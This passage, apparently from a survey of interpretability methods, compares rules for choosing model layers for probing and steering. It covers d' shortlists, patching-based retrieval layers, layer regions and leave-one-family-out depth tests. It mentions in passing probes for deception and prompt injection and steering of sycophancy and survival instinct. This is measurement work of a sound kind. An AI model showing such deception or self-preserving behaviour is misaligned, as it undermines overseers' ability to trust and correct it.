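The tolerance shrinks as the signal weakens. A peak of 1.00 allows a loss of 0.025, but a peak of 0.60 allows only 0.005, which is usually smaller than the sampling error, so the rule behaves much like the highest-score rule. Mallen and colleagues fall back on the middle layer if no layer qualifies, but the best layer always qualifies unless every layer scores below 0.5. The rule therefore selects a layer even when none has a useful signal, so a study also needs a minimum score. The rule can also choose a layer that is too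 early when a word or phrase gives the label away. Basing the tolerance on the sampling error would solve the problem with weak signals, but avoiding the early choice requires a selection split without such words or phrases.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* uses a stricter version of this rule. It takes the layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, or the earliest such layer if several tie. For deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000, so the rule chose layer 12, although every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996. The paper scored the layers with a difference-of-means probe and then used the same layer for its logistic-regression probes, which it acknowledges gives the difference-of-means probe a mild advantage. It tested the rule on only this model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses every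 layer that is at least 40% of the way through the network and has a training AUROC of 0.95 or more. The 40% limit excludes many early shortcuts, but it would also have excluded layer 2 of 32, the best layer for Dong and colleagues' injection probe in Qwen3.5-9B.

### Choosing a steering layer by class separation

Because steering sweeps are expensive, a cheap way to narrow the search is worth having. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used the separation of the two classes in the training activations, a measure that Braun and colleagues had introduced for steering. They projected every training example onto the line through the two class means, which gives one number per example, and computed

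$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}},$$

where $m_\pm$ and $s_\pm^2$ are the mean and variance of these numbers in each class. If both classes are normal with equal variance, the AUROC along this line is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$. A $d'$ of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.983 and a $d'$ of 5 to 0.9998. At layers where AUROC is already close to its maximum, $d'$ can therefore still show which has the cleaner separation.

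Hundia and colleagues steered five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A full search over layers 10 to 31 with five strengths took 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ took five runs and achieved a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions. Trying the three layers with the highest $d'$ and keeping the one that did best on validation data took 15 runs and achieved 97%.

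The three-layer shortlist fails in some cases that the medians don't show. For hallucination in Gemma, it raised accuracy from 0.32 to 0.76, while the best layer reached 0.96. The shortlist also depends on which tokens supply the steering vector. When the models wrote free text, the single layer with the highest $d'$ achieved 89% of the best improvement with a vector averaged over the response, but 33% with a vector from the last token. The comparison also leaves out the last ten of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, so that model's best layer could be among them.

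Hundia and colleagues computed $d'$ on the same examples that built the steering vector, which inflates it. Suppose the labels were meaningless and each class had $N$ independent examples. The class means would still differ by chance, and for normally distributed activations that vary about equally in $D$ directions,

$$d' \approx \sqrt{2D/N}.$$

With 300 examples per class, this is about 1.0 for $D = 150$ and 0.5 for $D = 40$, so a layer with more varied activations gets a higher score from noise alone. The effect is minor for behaviours such as myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now), whose best layers had a $d'$ between about 5 and 10. It matters more for sycophancy and survival instinct, whose highest values were between 1.7 and 2.5. Building the vector on half of the training data and computing $d'$ on the other half would remove the inflation without any steering runs.

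Other shortcuts have done worse. Wang and colleagues proposed that steering works best where a probe is accurate enough and enough layers remain to amplify the change. They fitted the two thresholds separately for each of three models. The predicted layer was right in one model, one layer off in another, and nine layers too early in the third, where probing accuracy peaked near the start of the network. In all 14 models in *From Geometry to Behavior*, the layer where the steering vector stops changing direction was later than the best steering layer, by 3 to 25 layers (median 8). The paper describes the two layers as close, but all its reported results come from a layer sweep.

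A study can therefore reasonably shortlist steering layers by $d'$ and choose among them using validation data. If all of them fail, only a full sweep can show whether another layer would have worked.

### Layers defined by function, and regions of layers

Researchers studying a particular computation can choose a layer by finding where that computation happens, instead of by score as in the rules so far. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) did this in *Shifting Mechanisms* for 22 models from eight families, to compare how models find an item in a long prompt. One of their tasks lists objects in boxes and asks which box contains a given object. Enouen and Galhotra copied activations from a second prompt into the first, one layer at a time. The second prompt's answer did not occur in the first prompt, so if the model gave that answer, the copied activations must already have contained it, and the retrieval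 had finished by that layer. They used the last layer before this happened.

This definition gives every model the layer just before the same event, whatever its depth. In Gemma-3 4B, the event was sharp. Copying at layer 23 did not transfer the foreign answer, but copying at layer 24 almost always did. In Gemma-4 2B, the foreign answer became slightly more common after layer 24 but took over completely only from layer 30. Enouen and Galhotra chose layer 24 to be safe, but any layer from 24 to 29 could have been justified. They also located the layer with only one kind of question from the box task, then used that layer for 29 kinds. At the chosen layer, copying had no effect on 40.3% of the prompts in Gemma-4 12B, compared with 1.9% in Gemma-3 4B, so the measurement did not work equally well in all models.

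Choosing a layer by relative depth can also select the wrong type of layer. Some recent models, such as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, mix local layers, in which a token can attend only to nearby tokens, with global layers, in which it can attend to all earlier ones. The two types also encode token positions differently. In every such model that Enouen and Galhotra tested, the retrieval layer was global. Only one in five layers of Gemma-4 2B is global, so rounding a relative depth to the nearest layer will usually select a local one.

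A region of layers avoids the false precision of a single number. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measured how far apart two classes are at each layer,

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B)}},$$

where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the class means at layer $\ell$, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the total variance within a class. The lowest points between the peaks of this curve are the boundaries of the regions. Across 35 models and seven concepts, a concept had an average of 2.2 regions per model. In Pythia-1.4B, the order of events in time was most separable at layers 4 and 12 of 24. A study that compares only the highest peaks could therefore match the early region in one family with the late region in another.

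Henry's measure divides by the variance in all directions, including those unrelated to the concept, so probes can perform very differently at two layers with equal $S$, especially in anisotropic models. The region boundaries depend on settings such as the smallest peak that counts. Every layer belongs to some region, so being in a region is not evidence of a strong signal. In GPT-2 XL, the region for causation covered all 48 layers. Henry also predicted that interventions would work best in the middle of a region, but the data did not support this. The second version of the paper retracts several claims of the first.

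A simpler region is the set of layers whose selection score is within a stated tolerance of the best. Researchers can compute this region for each family and look for relative depths that fall in every family's region. Any such depth is a candidate for the preset layer in the next study. If the regions share no depth, no single relative depth is within tolerance for every family.

### Testing a depth rule on a family it hasn't seen

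Researchers can test a depth rule by deriving it from all but one model family, applying it to the remaining family, and comparing the layer it gives with the layer chosen on that family directly.

Raj, for example, chose steering layers for seven behaviours, and in the two Llama models and Mistral these were between 0.35 and 0.52 of the depth, with a midpoint of 0.435. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, and Raj divides the layer number by $L-1$, so the midpoint corresponds to layer 0.435 × 27 ≈ 12. But the layers chosen on Qwen2.5's own validation data were 17 to 19. The table repeats this test for each family, using the midpoint between the shallowest and deepest layers chosen in the other two.

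| Family left out | Depths chosen in the other families | Rule | Predicted layer | Layers chosen on the family itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.35–0.52 | 0.435 | 12 | 17–19 |
| Mistral | 0.35–0.70 | 0.529 | 16 | 13–15 |
| Llama | 0.42–0.70 | 0.562 | 17 | 11–16 |

The rule misses the best layer in every family, by one to seven layers. The size of the miss doesn't show how much worse steering gets, so a full test would steer at the predicted layer and the best layer on the test split, then apply the tolerance set in advance.

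The gap between Llama and Qwen2.5 also appears in other measurements. *From Geometry to Behavior* chose layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for steering towards analogies, and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The same relative depth as in Llama would be layer 10 in Qwen. Enouen and Galhotra's retrieval layer was 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B and 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B.

The test has to leave out whole families, because a rule can look better than it is when it is tested on models from the same family. The retrieval layer in Qwen2.5 72B is 62 of 80. Scaling this to the 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B gives layer 22, which is correct, but that doesn't show how well the rule would work on Llama.

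When a study covers few families, success in all of them is only weak evidence that a layer-selection rule will work in new ones. If a rule succeeds in all $F$ families and these are a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in new families is $1 - 0.05^{1/F}$. This is 63% for three families and 31% for eight.

*Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a depth rule on new models and found that it held. In this system, one model describes a scene with words from a shared list, and a second model adds its own vectors for those words to its residual stream and answers questions about the scene. The study used four development models to choose a relative depth of 0.2 for adding the vectors, then kept that depth fixed for nine newer models, four of them from families with no development model. The newer models answered all four questions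 correctly in 72.0% to 98.3% of cases, depending on the pair of models. When Gemma 4 chose the words, adding the vectors at 0.4 to 0.6 of the depth, as in the original design, succeeded in less than 15% of cases in the seven smaller models.

This success may not extend to rules for deeper layers. Among the development models, adding word vectors at the input, which amounts to putting the words in the prompt, worked at least as well, so an early depth probably suits most models in this task. When Li and colleagues tested which of five depths each new model could use, a rule based on depth alone was wrong in 7 of 45 cases. The errors are consistent with a cut-off at 0.35, since six models could not use that depth and one could still use 0.5. A short test on each new model, run without the task's scenes, predicted all 45 cases correctly, and Li and colleagues had committed to its predictions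 before the depth scans. A depth rule can be a good first guess, but a short test on the new model was a better guide.

### Layers, controls and cost for each claim

| Claim | Layers needed | Controls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept is readable in every family | The preset layer if it scores well, otherwise a sweep | Embedding baseline, shuffled labels, data without the suspected shortcut | One pass per text and one small classifier per layer |
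| One family represents the concept better than another | The preset layer and each model's own frozen layer | The controls above, identical splits, an untrained copy of each model, the selection penalty | A sweep in every model and enough test data to detect the difference |
| One relative depth works in all families | The full profile of every model | A tolerance set in advance, and a test on each family left out in turn | Labelled data in every family, and many families |
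| A direction carries over to another model | Several pairs of layers for each pair of models | The target model's own direction, a random direction, a map between poorly matched layers | Activations from both models on the same texts, and one map per pair of layers |
| Steering works in one model but not in another | Every layer, or a shortlist by $d'$ followed by a full sweep if it fails | A search over strengths, a direction built from shuffled labels, side effects on other tasks | New text or answers for every layer and strength, usually the largest cost |
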